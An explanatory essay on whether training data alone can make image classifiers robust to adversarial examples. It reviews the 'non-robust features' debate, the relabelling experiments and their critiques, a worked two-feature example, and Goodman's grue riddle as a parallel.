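# Whether training data alone can teach a model human-like robustness

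## Adversarial examples and features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Photographs are the best-studied case. A model may label pictures of animals and vehicles about as well as a person would, then mislabel nearly all of them after small adjustments to their pixels. A model is robust to such changes if its answers stay correct. People are robust to them almost by definition, because researchers pick changes that people overlook. Standard models lack this robustness, and it is an open question whether better training data could supply it. The answer depends largely on why adversarial examples exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) started a long debate by arguing that the changes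 alter patterns that people do not see but that really do predict the correct label.

### Classifiers and standard training

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, stored as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs widely used in this field, has ten labels. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, scaled here from 0 to 1. A neural network computes its label from those numbers using many adjustable quantities called parameters, written together as $\theta$ in the formulas below.

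Theory treats each image $x$ and its correct label $y$ as a random draw from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, an imagined source that yields every kind of picture with its own frequency. Nobody can write $\mathcal{D}$ down. Researchers have samples from it: a training set, to which they fit the parameters, and a test set, which they hold back to measure accuracy. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ gives a penalty that is small when the model puts high confidence on the correct label. Standard training looks for the parameters with the lowest average penalty:

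$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the distribution, though in practice training uses the average over the training set instead. The formula has no term for altered images or for how the model arrives at a label, so two models with the same average loss count as equally good.

### Perturbation sets and adversarial training

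The designer of a system has to specify which changes to an image are slight enough that they should not alter the answer. These changes $\delta$ form the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$. This set is usually a ball, which contains every change up to some size $\varepsilon$, and size is usually measured with one of two norms. The max norm, or $L_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value, so the ball contains every $\delta$ with $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for all $i$. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so the condition is $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$.

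Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the max norm by the way computers store images. Digital images often keep only 8 bits per pixel value, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so it makes no sense for a classifier to respond to them. Later work allows larger changes, commonly up to 8/255. These limits only roughly approximate what looks the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose their set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity and left fuller notions of it to future work.

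The standard method of searching the ball for an adversarial example, projected gradient descent, computes how the loss would change if each pixel value rose a little. It then moves all the values one small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. Such small changes can do so much damage because they add up across thousands of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a simple linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, then shifting every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by $\varepsilon m n$. When $n is large, this change can be large even if $\varepsilon$ is too small to see.

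Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. It correctly labelled 94.1% of unaltered test images. Its accuracy fell to 3.7% when an attack could shift each pixel value by up to 3/255, and to 0.7% when the limit was 8/255.

Adversarial training is the main countermeasure. It replaces each training image by the worst version of it that the perturbation set allows:

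$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Mądry and colleagues framed adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the inner maximization finds the attack and the outer minimization trains the model against it. They showed that projected gradient descent solves the inner problem well enough in practice. Their best CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Crawford and colleagues does better, with 83.2% accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255 and 61.6% at 8/255, but it classifies only 87.8% of unaltered images correctly, about six points lower than the standard model.

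### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues deliberately define a feature broadly, as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data distribution. How furry the picture looks would count, and so would a weighted sum of several hundred scattered pixel values that nobody would think to compute. They define their terms for a two-class problem with labels $+1$ and $-1$.

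A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, that is, if for some positive $\rho$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

It is robust if the correlation stays positive when an adversary picks the most damaging allowed change to every image, so that for some positive $\gamma$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

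where "inf" means the lowest value that any change in the set can produce. A non-robust feature, in their sense, is useful on ordinary images but fails the second condition: the adversary can turn its correlation with the label around. Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and an allowed change can shift its value by at most 0.1. The worst case is 0.7, and the feature is robust. If another has a correlation of 0.3 and an allowed change can shift it by 0.5, the worst case is −0.2, and a model that relies on it will be wrong more often than right.

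Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes somebody has decided should not matter. For example, if one pupil always writes in blue ink and another in black, a teacher can tell which of them wrote an unsigned essay from either the ink or the handwriting. If the pupils swap pens, the ink points to the wrong pupil but the handwriting still points to the right one. Ink is therefore a useful non-robust feature relative to a perturbation set that includes swapping pens. If the perturbation set instead allows the pupils to type their essays but requires each to keep to their own colour, ink is robust and handwriting is not. The comparison is imperfect in one respect, since the teacher can see the ink.

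Standard training does not take that decision into account. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of features, and any useful feature helps lower the average loss. Training therefore does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over an equally predictive pattern that means nothing to a person. But under the adversarial loss, relying on a non-robust feature hurts the classifier, because the inner maximum selects a perturbation that makes the feature count against the correct label.

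### The relabelling experiment

The definitions don't establish whether photographs contain non-robust features strong enough to explain adversarial examples. Adversarial examples might instead exploit accidental sensitivities that training left in one particular model and that don't help classify new pictures. Ilyas and colleagues devised an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

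1. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on the original images in the standard way.
2. For each training image they picked a target class $t$. In one version they drew the target at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, under which every image of a class moves to the next class on the list and the last class moves to the first.
3. They perturbed the image towards the target, with 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the classifier's loss for $t$. The change had to stay within an $L_2$ distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which, if spread evenly over the image, comes to about two of the 255 brightness steps per value.
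4. They threw away the correct label and labelled the perturbed image as $t$.
5. They trained a new model on the relabelled images, again in the standard way, and tested it on untouched images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats for no visible reason. The second classifier still worked on real pictures. If the perturbations had carried only quirks of the first classifier, the second would have learned those quirks and failed. The table gives the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues report on untouched test images from CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs that they sorted into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects, and the allowed distance for it was 3.

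| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the other column, the dog group includes 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes, so a model that always answered "dog" might score well over half if the test images keep those proportions. But training on either relabelled set would not lead a model to do this, because random targets are spread evenly over the groups and the fixed rule gives dog pictures a different label.

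The result has held up. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each independently reproduced the experiment. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their models on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, and found 55% and 44%, so the models' accuracy did not depend only on peculiarities of the original test images.

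### Why the fixed targets matter more

The random-target accuracies are higher, but the fixed-target ones are better evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain the weakness of random targets with an example in which a single robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. When the images are relabelled at random, the feature is uncorrelated with the new labels. The attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards each image's new label, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A new model can learn from this weak correlation, and so learn the ordinary, visible difference between cats and dogs. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that this leakage of robust features accounts for part of the random-target accuracy.

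With fixed targets, the same calculation gives the opposite result. Every cat has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", so the feature starts with a correlation of −1 with the new labels, and the attack can only raise it to −0.9. A model that learns from the visible content of these images will learn to call cats dogs and will be wrong on the unmodified test set. Only features that the perturbation has flipped can lead it to the correct answer.

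The new model could have learned from either the visible content or the perturbations, because the visible content also predicted the shifted labels during training. Ilyas and colleagues tested which it had learned by comparing the CIFAR-10 model's answers on test images with both the correct and the shifted labels. The answers matched the correct labels on 43.7% of images, the shifted labels on 16.2%, and neither on the remaining 40% or so. They then repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network as the first classifier, so that the perturbations no longer planted strongly predictive non-robust features. This time the new model agreed with the correct labels on 5.8% of images and with the shifted labels on 65.5%. This control seems the most persuasive part of the experiment, because it shows what a model learns from the same kind of mislabelled data when the invisible signal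 is mostly absent.

Different networks also share these features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. Adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from those images. This suggests that adversarial examples built against one model tend to work on others because models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features.

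In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new model on these filtered images in the standard way. It classified 85.4% of unaltered test images correctly, and 48.2% under attacks of $L_2$ size 0.25, compared with 4.5% for an ordinary model under the same attacks. The gain may not hold under stronger attacks. In the rerun by Crawford and colleagues, a model trained on filtered images scored 42.2% under max-norm attacks of size 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255.

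### A "human phenomenon"

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) claimed that ordinary image collections contain useful non-robust features and that standard training gives a model no reason to avoid them, so removing a model's accidental defects will not by itself eliminate adversarial examples. They did not claim that every adversarial example works through useful features, and Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that do not. The explanation is still unsettled. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than its units can keep separate.

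They concluded from this that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". These features are non-robust under a notion of similarity that people chose, and a classifier that uses them is doing what its training objective rewards. They also drew a consequence for interpretability, the effort to explain a model's decisions to people. They saw no way for an explanation to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while the model relies on patterns that people cannot perceive.

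Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that resistance to adversarial examples must somehow be built into the training procedure, because standard training does not require it. Ilyas and colleagues later wrote more specifically that robust and interpretable models "will require explicitly encoding *human priors* into the training process". A prior here is a preference among features that does not come from the data or the accuracy objective, and they regarded adversarial training as one way to impose it.

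## The argument that robustness must come from outside the data

The call for human priors rests on a four-step argument that Ilyas and colleagues make in pieces across their paper.

1. Some non-robust features really do predict the correct label on new, unaltered images.
2. Standard training ranks features only by how well they predict the label.
3. The training data and the accuracy objective therefore give a model no reason to prefer a robust feature to an equally useful non-robust one.
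4. If a model is to prefer robust features, something else has to supply the preference.

Step 1 is an empirical claim, and the relabelling experiment is the main evidence for it. Step 2 is closer to algebra. In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, a classifier adds up its features $f$ with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

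If the labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common, the term with $b$ averages to zero, leaving $-\sum_f w_f\,\rho_f$, where $\rho_f$ is the correlation of feature $f$ with the label. Nothing else about a feature enters the formula, so its behaviour under perturbation cannot affect the result. If the weight vector has a fixed length (otherwise the loss could decrease without bound), the best choice makes each weight proportional to the feature's usefulness, $\rho_f$. Losses used in practice also depend on how features overlap, but they are still averages over unperturbed examples.

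Step 3 covers only the data and the objective. A network's architecture and training procedure also make some features easier to learn than others, and they might favour robust ones. That preference would still come from outside the data, even if nobody had supplied it on purpose. Ilyas and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this point. They write in a footnote that the existence of useful non-robust features is enough to keep models vulnerable unless training explicitly discourages their use. But in their replies to critics, the same six researchers, listed as Engstrom and colleagues, accept that a model need not learn every useful feature in its data, and that only certain architectures may be able to learn the harmful ones. The weaker statement seems right to us, because a feature can exist in the data without a given learner finding it.

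### Three strengths of the conclusion

People can mean different things by step 4. The weakest version is that the accuracy objective neither rewards nor penalizes robustness. This follows directly from the formula above and is hard to dispute.

A stronger version of the argument holds that labelled examples of one task, such as photographs sorted into ten classes, cannot identify the right invariances, meaning the changes to an input that should not change the answer, so collecting more examples of the same kind would not help. This version needs a step beyond the four above, which is to show that the same labelled data are compatible with different perturbation sets and that a classifier can be robust under one set and fragile under another.

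The strongest version of the argument is that no data could supply the preference, whether labels for other tasks, video, or records of which pictures people find alike. The argument does not establish this, and one of the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues counts against it. Standard training on their filtered CIFAR-10 images produced a partly robust model, so someone given only those images would have got some robustness from data and an ordinary objective. The preference still came from people, because the adversarially trained network used to filter the images learned it from a perturbation set that people chose. Data can therefore supply the preference, at least in part, and the practical question is where such data would come from.

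A defender of the strongest version could answer that a learner needs some preference among hypotheses before it can learn anything from such records. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction concerns this problem, which would apply to all learning from examples.

### Silent data and opposing data

Step 3 compares equally useful features. In such cases, an accurate robust classifier and an accurate non-robust one both exist, so their accuracy on the data gives no basis for choosing between them.

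Suppose each input consists of two numbers, which are always (1, 0.1) for one class and (−1, −0.1) for the other. A rule that uses only the sign of the first number is always right, and so is a rule that uses only the sign of the second. If an adversary can move each input by a straight-line distance of up to 0.4, the first rule still scores 100%, but the second scores 0%. A million more examples from the same source would not help a model choose between the two rules. A labelled example at (1, −0.1) would help, but the source never produces one. Adversarial training gets around this by creating such inputs and keeping the original label, relying on the designer's judgment that a small shift does not change the class.

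Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-feature problem in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and one of them is also perfectly robust. They state that any standard loss will lead to an accurate but non-robust boundary, and that adversarial training finds the robust one by ignoring a predictive feature. The loss does distinguish slightly between the accurate classifiers, since it rewards confidence as well as correctness. But the robust classifier is just as accurate as the others, so selecting it requires some criterion besides accuracy.

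Training data can also work against robustness, when non-robust features add accuracy that the robust ones cannot replace. The training objective then rewards the non-robust classifier. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that real data are often like this. The study used five collections of small medical images to compare standard training with a form of adversarial training that penalises any change in the prediction under attack. Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. The drop across the five collections ranged from 2 to 12 points.

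Some of that loss may come from the difficulty of adversarial training rather than the value of the features it suppresses. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a robust learner discards some of the information in each example, so it should need more examples to do equally well.

Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images degraded with noise, blur, contrast changes and compression. There the order was reversed, and the adversarially trained network did better on four of the five collections. Its balanced accuracy was 45.78% on the tissue slides and 60.90% on the retinal scans, compared with 24.89% and 27.72% for the standard network. So robustness in the sense used here went with lower accuracy on clean images but usually with higher accuracy on degraded ones. They did not include the degraded images in training, and they note that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

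### A worked example

A problem with two numbers per input is small enough to solve by hand. It shows that training data can work against robustness, and how much the result depends on how one measures a perturbation.

The two classes are equally common. In one class the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ have means 1 and 0.2, and in the other −1 and −0.2. Within each class, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$. The class means are farther apart for $x_1$, but $x_2$ separates the classes more reliably because its noise is smaller relative to the gap between its means.

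The most accurate classifier for this problem weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of $1/1^2 = 1$ and $0.2/0.1^2 = 20$. It predicts the class from the sign of $x_1 + 20x_2$. For the positive class, this score has mean 5 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1^2 + (20\times 0.1)^2} = \sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. The mean is 2.24 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is right 98.7% of the time.

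An adversary who can shift the input by a straight-line distance of 0.4 does the most harm by shifting it in the direction opposite the weight vector. This lowers the score by $0.4\times\sqrt{1^2+20^2}$, or about 8.01, so the mean score drops from 5 to −3.01 and accuracy falls to 8.9%. A classifier that uses $x_1$ alone is 84.1% accurate on unperturbed inputs, but the same adversary can lower its mean score only from 1 to 0.6, which leaves its accuracy at 72.6%.

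Multiplying the second number by 10 throughout, as in switching from centimetres to millimetres, changes its means to plus and minus 2 and its standard deviation to 1. The best classifier still makes the same decision about every input, and all the accuracies on unperturbed inputs stay the same. But in the new units its score is $x_1 + 2x_2$, and a shift of length 0.4 lowers that by only $0.4\times\sqrt{5}$, or 0.89. Its accuracy under attack rises from 8.9% to 96.7%.

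| Classifier uses | No perturbation | Shifts of 0.4, original units | Shifts of 0.4, new units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | 98.7% | 8.9% | 96.7% |
| First number only | 84.1% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Second number only | 97.7% | 2.3% | 94.5% |

The formal definitions give the same result. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that for a feature that is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $a$, the worst-case correlation with the label splits into two terms:

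$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \;-\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the ordinary usefulness of the feature. In the second term, $\|a\|_*$ is the most that a shift of length 1 can move the weighted sum, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is how much the sum typically varies over the data. In the example, the first number has usefulness 0.71 and the second 0.89. In the original units their worst-case values are 0.42 and −0.89, so the second number is a non-robust feature. In the new units the values are 0.42 and 0.72, so the second number is now more robust than the first, although it predicts the class as well as before.

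Even whether robustness conflicts with accuracy depends on the units. In the original units, the linear classifier that does best under attack uses roughly $x_1 + 0.56x_2$. It scores 74.3% under attack and 86.7% without one, so robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by 12 points. In the new units, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust linear one.

The labelled examples give no reason to prefer one set of units. One could reply that a distance can be derived from the data by measuring each shift relative to the natural variation within a class. That distance is the same in either set of units, and under it the most accurate classifier here is also the most robust linear one. But using it assumes that how much a change matters depends only on its size relative to how much the data vary in that direction. For photographs, this assumption would often conflict with human perception,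 because people cannot see many of the small patterns that vary little and predict well.

Robustness therefore depends on a distance that the labelled data do not determine. This supplies the extra step needed to argue that labelled examples of one task cannot teach robustness on their own. It does not support the broader claim that no data can, because a record of which shifts people notice would also be data and would help settle the units in which the distance is measured.

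### Two mismatched distances

Ilyas and colleagues prove more general results for a problem of the same type. The two classes follow normal distributions in $d$ dimensions, with means $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The learner estimates the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable.

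A fitted model of this kind defines its own distance, called the Mahalanobis distance. Under it, a shift $\delta$ has length $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, so a shift of a given size is longer in directions where the data vary less. In the worked example with its original units, a shift of 0.4 has Mahalanobis length 0.4 along the first number and 4 along the second. The adversary's limit uses ordinary distance, which weights both directions equally.

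Theorem 1 expresses vulnerability as a mismatch between these two distances. For simplicity, it replaces the hard limit on the adversary with a price $C$ on the size of the shift (the derivation charges for squared length). Up to a constant factor, the extra loss that the adversary can cause is

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^2-d$$

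where $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the variances in the separate directions and $C$ has to be larger than one divided by the smallest of them. A term in the sum becomes very large as $C\sigma_i$ comes down towards 1, so the directions in which the data vary least do most of the damage. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss is lowest when all the variances are equal, which is when the two distances agree apart from a constant. The worked example has variances of 1 and 0.01. With $C = 200$ the formula gives 3.01, whereas splitting the same total evenly, at 0.505 each, gives 0.04.

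The theorem is limited as an account of misclassification. The class means do not appear in the formula because the loss measures how improbable the perturbed input is under the fitted model rather than how often the model gives the wrong label. Accuracy figures, like those in the table above, have to be calculated separately.

Theorem 2 describes what the learner estimates if it trains against the adversary. The mean is the same as before. For perturbation sizes $\varepsilon$ below some threshold, the covariance becomes

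$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that falls as $\varepsilon$ rises. With no adversary, $1/\lambda$ is zero and the formula returns the true covariance. As the adversary gets stronger, the identity matrix $I$, which represents ordinary distance, makes up a larger share of the result. The learner then treats low-variance directions as noisier than they are, and so relies on them less.

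In the worked example with its original units, setting $1/\lambda$ to 0.1 raises the variances from 1 and 0.01 to about 1.19 and 0.137. The weight on the second number, relative to the first, falls from 20 to about 1.7. The resulting classifier scores 90.8% on unperturbed inputs and 70.4% under shifts of 0.4.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the size of the perturbations sets the balance between the data and the prior that adversarial training imposes. That prior is the distance measure the designer picked, so a designer who measured shifts in the rescaled units would get a different mixture from the same data.

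### Objections to the claim that non-robust features are predictive

Most of the published criticism concerns step 1. Nakkiran challenged it by building adversarial examples that carry no useful feature. Like an ordinary attack, his pushes one network towards a target label, but it also requires the image to keep its correct label for ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. Under a max-norm limit of 8/255, both attacks fooled the original network at least 98% of the time. The ordinary attack also produced the target label in a newly trained network 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Nakkiran's.

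He then repeated the relabelling experiment, with fixed targets, on his own examples. The new network gave the correct label on 2.5% of ordinary test images and the shifted label on 75.9%. It had learned from the visible content of the pictures and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

Nakkiran also described a problem in which networks can become vulnerable even though, he argues, the data have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear rule resists changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to change its answer on almost all test images. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.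 Avoiding overfitting solves the problem in this case, without anyone having to supply a preference about perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both constructions, since fixing such bugs would still leave the examples that work through useful features. They add that a new network learns nothing from examples that fail to transfer between networks, as one would expect if shared features explain transfer. We think this adequately defends step 1, which is only the claim that some predictive non-robust features exist.

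Another part of their reply is weaker. They argue that if ordinary attacks leaked only a little useful signal, a new network would still learn mainly from the visible content, whereas their own network gave the correct label more often than the shifted one. But when Nakkiran ran the ordinary max-norm attack, his new network gave the shifted label on 40.4% of test images and the correct one on 23.7%. With an attack measured in $L_2$ distance, the figures were 27.3% and 33.2%. Useful signal was present in both cases, but whether the network relied on it more than on the visible content depended on the attack.

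The mix of the two kinds of adversarial example seems to depend on the size of the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and measured how much each adversarial change altered the copies' average prediction. If the average barely moved, they counted the example as a bug of the original network. By this measure, weak attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly used non-robust features. The two kinds also responded differently to random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while about 86% of examples built by Nakkiran's method reverted to the original image's label. The measure assumes that anything the copies share comes from the data, but networks of the same design might also share defects.

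Nakkiran calls the definition itself vacuous because, for every robust feature, one can define a non-robust feature that agrees with it on the whole data distribution and differs only on perturbed inputs. We think he is right that the definition reveals little about a particular dataset. But the construction also lends some support to the later steps of the argument, because it is an extreme case in which no sample could ever distinguish the two features.

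Goh found a related flaw in the definition, which counts a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless, easily perturbed one as useful and non-robust. For example, an attack could shift a robust feature with usefulness 0.8 by 0.1, and an unrelated feature with usefulness 0 by 5. Mixed in equal parts and rescaled, the two features have a usefulness of 0.57 and a worst case of about −2.97. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition allows this, but they point out that the fixed-target experiment rules it out as an explanation for their results. An attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part, so a new network would attach the useful part to the wrong label and fail on real images. Both sides consider finding a better definition an open problem.

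Goh's work on leakage measures the weakness of the random-target experiment. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear model on those features alone, using the relabelled CIFAR-10 images. With random targets, the new model reached 23.5% accuracy on real test images, compared with 10% for guessing. This is a lower bound on the leakage, since features from a deep network might leak more. With fixed targets, the model reached only 6.81%, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version of the experiment.

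The same caution applies to one result from Mouton and colleagues, who used only random targets. Their networks trained on relabelled tissue slides scored 59.24%, against 11% for guessing. Leaked robust features may explain part of that score, so the accuracy their adversarially trained networks lost is useful as separate evidence.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that predicting labels is too weak a test of whether a feature is useful. They argue that a truly useful feature should help under several ways of learning. They built one set of images that kept mainly a classifier's robust features and another that kept mainly its non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set with supervised learning and with three methods that use no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise.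 They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They describe non-robust features as shortcuts that work only within one way of learning.

The test may put non-robust features at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues made each image in the non-robust set by starting from a different, randomly chosen picture, whose visible content has nothing to do with the label. Without labels, nothing in training favors a faint pattern over that content. Step 1 only needs the features to predict labels, and Li and colleagues agree that they do under supervised learning. They also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels, and found that those did not carry over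 to other methods either. This suggests that changing the objective changes which non-robust features a model learns, but does not stop it from learning them.

Non-robust features that are useful on average can also do harm on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard models there even without an adversary. This does not contradict step 1, because usefulness is defined as an average over the whole distribution.

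The objections limit how much of the problem the argument can explain. Li and colleagues report that networks trained on supposedly robust images still have little robustness under strong attacks, and conclude that the data are not the only source of vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition inside the network may be the primary cause. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed superposition. In a ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only the second effect, so the direction of cause is unclear for realistic networks. Engstrom and colleagues had already limited their claim to saying that the dataset plays some role and that no component of standard training makes a network vulnerable on every dataset. They disclaimed the view that adversarial examples are "purely a result of the dataset".

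## The same problem in the philosophy of induction

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past cases can fit two rival generalisations equally well, leaving open which one to apply to future cases. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) compares Goodman's puzzle with the one raised by non-robust features. The comparison is exact for some features that critics have constructed, but it does not hold for those that networks find in photographs.

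### Green and grue

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Only some generalisations gain support from their instances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates this with two examples. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in a room who happens to be a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is one. The two generalisations have the same grammatical form, so their form cannot explain the difference.

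Goodman made the problem harder by inventing the predicate "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time $t$, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before $t$. No emerald has to change colour for this to apply. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But for an emerald first examined after $t$, the first generalisation predicts green and the second predicts blue.

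Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition refers to a time and that of "green" does not, since this depends on which words we take as basic. He introduced a second predicate, "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before $t$ and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "examined before $t$ and grue, or not so examined and bleen", which refers to a time. Each pair of words defines the other by the same formula, so neither grammar nor meaning shows which pair is the right one for making predictions.

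Norton (2006), in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, thinks this symmetry proves less than it seems to. Ordinarily, some facts distinguish the regular description from the grue-like one, and an account of induction can use them. He thinks the riddle defeats only accounts that cannot use them, such as one that simply counts favourable instances.

The matched pairs of robust and non-robust features in Nakkiran's objection have this structure, since the two features in each pair agree on every ordinary image. A model that learns from accuracy alone is therefore like someone who has only the notebook of emeralds. Norton's reply also applies here, because a record of which changes people notice would distinguish the two features.

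### Features that keep predicting

The green and grue generalisations make different predictions about every emerald first examined after $t$, so one such emerald refutes at least one of them. For non-robust features, there is no date after which ordinary new examples would do the same. In the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, networks that had learned from these features classified new, unaltered photographs well above chance. The features pass the ordinary test of an inductive rule, which is whether it works on new cases from the same source, but fail on inputs that an adversary builds.

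Green and grue also fit past observations equally well, which real features seldom do. In the earlier worked example, in its original units, the fragile number predicted better than the robust one. Someone choosing on that evidence would have a good reason to pick the fragile number, but past observations give no such reason to pick grue over green.

The two cases also differ in what makes an answer correct. Anyone who digs up an emerald after $t$ can look at it to find out its colour, whereas the designer of a perturbed photograph decides beforehand that a small change does not alter the label. Buckner goes further and holds that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image depicts, because it was made only to get people and networks to classify it differently. That seems too strong for a slightly altered photograph of a dog, since a dog was in front of the camera. It is more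 plausible for patterns that an attacker generates from scratch.

### Entrenchment and similarity

Goodman described how people in fact choose between predicates like "green" and "grue", and thought that no deeper justification was available. People have projected "green", and other words that pick out the same things, from past to future cases far more often than "grue". He called this history of use entrenchment. If two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a hypothesis as projectible if it has some support, no counterexamples and cases left to check, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.

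Applied to images, Goodman's rule would favour features such as ears and tails over a weighted sum of scattered pixel values, for which no language has a word. But the rule applies only when both features have predicted equally well. When the non-robust feature has predicted better, the rule gives no reason to trade accuracy for robustness. The rule also does not tie entrenchment to human perception. If machines came to do most of the classifying, and their predictions counted as part of the practice, the patterns they use could become entrenched as well.

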